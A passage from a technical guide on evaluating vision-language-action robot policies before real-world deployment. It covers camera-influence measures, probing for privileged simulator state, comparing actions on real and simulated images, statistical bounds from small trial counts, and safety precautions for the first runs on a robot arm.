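Suh and colleagues tried to repair the faults by replacing π0.5's internal features for the black scene image with the average features of normal training images. Success rose from 34 to 97 of 150 attempts, even though the average contains nothing about the current scene. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from how π0.5 responded to blackness. For a black wrist image, the replacement made almost no difference (35 and 36 successes).

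Trying several replacements helps to expose this problem. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered objects and parts of the robot with background, black or a mosaic. If the success rate falls with only one of these, the replacement itself is a likely cause. They also blocked connections inside the models. They caution against equating the resulting failures with failures on naturally unfamiliar images.

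A smaller change is less likely to confuse the policy. Suh and colleagues shifted the target object by 3 cm in one camera's view but not in the other's, and recorded the movement that the policy proposed without carrying it out. Let u₀ be the proposed movement when both cameras show the original position, u₁ when both show the shifted one, and u_c when only camera c does. The influence of camera c is

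P_c = (u_c − u₀) · (u₁ − u₀) / ‖u₁ − u₀‖²

A value of 0 means the shift in that view alone had no effect in the relevant direction, and 1 means it had the full effect. When the gripper was less than 6 cm from the target, π0.5 with proprioception had a median of 0.87 for the wrist camera and 0.03 for the scene camera. At 24 to 40 cm, the medians were 0.61 and 0.38.

The same formula would work for a rendering artifact. The engineer would shift the cube and its shadow together to get u₁, and only the shadow to get u_c. A value near 1 would show that the policy locates the cube by its shadow, even if it had succeeded in every simulated trial.

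### Look for privileged state in the policy's features

Editing images is less useful when nobody knows where in the image a leak might be. An engineer can instead search for it with a probe like those Wei and colleagues used on co-trained policies. The engineer records one layer's activity together with the simulator's exact state, fits a linear model that predicts a quantity such as the cube's position from the activity, and tests the model's accuracy on separate episodes.

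A probe's error means little without comparisons. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains one probe for each coordinate of the simulator's state and compares the errors with those of a control probe trained on randomly shuffled targets. Probing a general image network that never learned the task is also useful for comparison. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), probes on networks pretrained on internet video located an object in a rendered scene with an error of 10 to 21 mm, compared with 84 mm for probes on raw pixels. Finding a visible cube's position to within a centimeter from a policy's features is therefore unremarkable.

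An engineer can check for a leak by training a probe to predict, from the policy's internal activations, something the camera shouldn't show, such as the position of a cube behind the gripper. If this probe does better than one given only the arm's joint positions and the elapsed time, the current image or the policy's memory of earlier images contains information about the cube's position. That memory is legitimate if the cube was visible earlier, so the cube should be hidden from the start of the test.

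Even then, the policy may not use what the probe finds, because later layers can ignore information from earlier ones (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover properties of a sentence from language models that could not have used those properties for their task.

Robot policies can encode information without relying on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes that identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy in five large robot models. Yet one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 96% of LIBERO-Object attempts with an empty instruction. When the team instructed π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

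A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, either. In *LCLA* (2026), a linear probe recovered almost nothing about the positions of the goal and obstacles from a navigation policy's features. Yet in 84.3% of cases, those features led to the same steering direction as features computed from privileged state.

To test whether a policy uses the information, the engineer has to remove it and watch the policy's behavior, a method that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced for language models. In the simplest version, if h is a layer's activity and w is the direction in which a linear probe reads the cube's position, the policy continues with

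h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Removing a random direction instead of w provides a control. If removing w changes the policy's actions much more than removing the random direction does, the policy probably used the information w encodes. If the actions don't change, the network may still hold a second copy of that information that the linear probe missed.

Grant and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. They recorded the policy's internal activity during one task, moved that task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and then inserted the recorded activity while the policy was supposed to do a different task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, whereas without the insertion it went to the new one. The inserted activity therefore controlled where the arm went, which a probe alone could not have shown.

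### Show the policy real images while the robot stands still

To collect real images safely, a person can steer the arm through the task while a program saves the images, the joint positions and the measured position of the cube. The simulator then sets up each saved moment and renders the same view. The policy proposes an action for both images, but the robot carries out neither. The difference is

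Δ = ‖ π(o_real, q, ε) − π(o_sim, q, ε) ‖

where o_real and o_sim are the two images, q is the arm's state, and ε stands for any random numbers that the policy draws. Keeping q and ε the same means that only the images can cause a difference. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) used a similar comparison in 180 situations, but held the image fixed and removed the arm's state instead.

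Two other measurements help interpret Δ. Comparing the policy's actions on two real photographs of a motionless scene shows how much sensor noise alone changes the action, and moving the simulated cube by 1 cm shows how much a change in the scene does. If noise changes the proposed movement by 1 mm and switching from simulated to real images changes it by 12 mm, the policy is likely to miss a small cube.

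The engineer can then look for the cause by pairing real color with simulated depth, and simulated color with real depth. If only the real depth changes the action, the engineer can add the real camera's holes (pixels with no depth reading) to the simulated depth to see whether they are enough to cause the change. Errors that are always in the same direction suggest that the policy is misreading a cue, while scattered errors suggest that it can't interpret the input reliably. A misplaced simulated camera also produces a constant error, so the engineer first has to check that the cube's outlines line up in the real and simulated images.

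Similar internal activity is weaker evidence than similar actions. Sedlacek and colleagues replayed one real trajectory in simulation and compared where π0's attention fell in about 280 pairs of frames. The average similarity was 0.85 out of 1, but a small difference in attention could still change a grasp.

The main weakness of testing with recorded images is that the policy's actions don't affect which images it receives next. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) explains that on a moving robot, a policy encounters situations that its own actions create, and its errors accumulate. A comparison of the first 20 steps would not have detected the frozen wrist camera that Suh and colleagues described.

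*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 versions of large robot models using a related measure, the difference between a policy's actions and a demonstrator's. The average error on recorded demonstrations had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success in simulation, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Counting only critical moments, such as grasping, and allowing for small differences in timing strengthened the correlation to −0.87. An engineer comparing real and simulated images should therefore look at the moments around the grasp separately.

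If the proposed actions match but the robot still fails, the simulator's physics may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replaying the commands from real trials in their simulator, so that images could not influence the result. They counted matching simulated and real outcomes in 79% to 91% of trials, depending on the task.

### Why a realism score cannot replace these tests

Measuring how closely simulated images resemble real ones does not show which parts of the images a policy relies on. A policy that uses a cube's shadow and one that uses its outline would get the same score, because the score is computed from the images alone. *DiffuDepGrasp* found that realistic-looking depth noise lowered the measured distance to real images, but the policy still never succeeded.

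A common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, shows how such a score can overlook a small cue:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀( 255² / average squared pixel difference )

In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the outline of a cube 13 pixels wide covers 48 pixels, or 0.3% of the image. If those 48 pixels differ from the real image by 50 brightness levels and the other pixels match exactly, the PSNR is 39.5 decibels. In *ReVeal*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of reconstructed workspace, which averaged only 12.5 to 13.2 decibels. The image with the wrong outline would look almost perfect by this measure, but a policy that locates the cube by the staircase pattern along its edges could still fail.

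Realism scores are more useful for choosing between simulators. In *ReVeal*, reconstructions that looked more like the real workspace better predicted the success of three robot models. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that visual quality matters, but that other factors also affect how predictive a simulator is. *AutoEval* (2025) found that the gap between simulation and reality affected some policies more than others and could change their ranking, so no single image score can be right for every policy.

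### What 20 trials on the robot can prove

Suppose the policy fails all 20 of its first trials on the robot. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At a one-sided confidence level of 95%, a policy that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, and one that succeeds in all 20 could still have a failure rate that high. With a single failure in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 21.6%. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

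These bounds assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of later use. The engineer should therefore vary the lighting and the cube's position, and fix the number of trials in advance. Calculating the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient also requires these real outcomes.

Comparing two policies requires more trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Despite this gap of almost 19 percentage points, there was an 11% probability that the second policy was better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes the stricter practice of a team at TRI, a robotics laboratory, which runs 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy is running. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed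 to establish a difference. In one case that the review cites, the number fell from 80 to 18.

### The first time the policy moves the arm

Suh and colleagues' WidowX trials illustrate precautions for running a policy that might fail. Their controller limited the size of each command and kept every arm joint at least one degree inside its firmware limits. An operator could end a trial early, and a timer stopped the robot after 130 seconds.

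Limiting the size of each command also limits the robot's speed. The controller sent nine commands per second and carried out eight before the policy received new images. If each command could move the gripper by at most 1 cm, the gripper's top speed would be 9 cm/s, and it could travel 8 cm before the policy reacted to anything new. If an operator took half a second to press the stop button, it could travel another 4.5 cm. For a first trial, the engineer can lower the limit further and have the policy process new images more often.

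A force limit stops the arm when its sensors measure more than a set force, including in contacts that happen too quickly for the operator to react. In their simulations, Suh and colleagues counted 100 N for a quarter of a second as a dangerous event, so the limit for a first trial should be well below that. A force limit doesn't prevent drops, which is a reason to start with a soft, light object and an otherwise empty table. People should also stay out of the arm's reach, because unexpected activation accounted for more than 60% of the 303 human–robot incidents in an analysis that Suh and colleagues cite.

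The program should also stop the arm if a camera image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one. Suh and colleagues used the same two signs to detect faults, but their program replaced the image features and let the policy continue. An exact repeat reliably indicates a fault in a real camera, because sensor noise makes successive images differ even when nothing moves.

The operator should record every unintended contact and count every emergency stop as a failure. If the trials go well, the engineer can raise the speed in steps. Successes at low speed don't count toward the 59 trials needed at full speed, because the limits change how the arm moves and therefore which images the policy receives.
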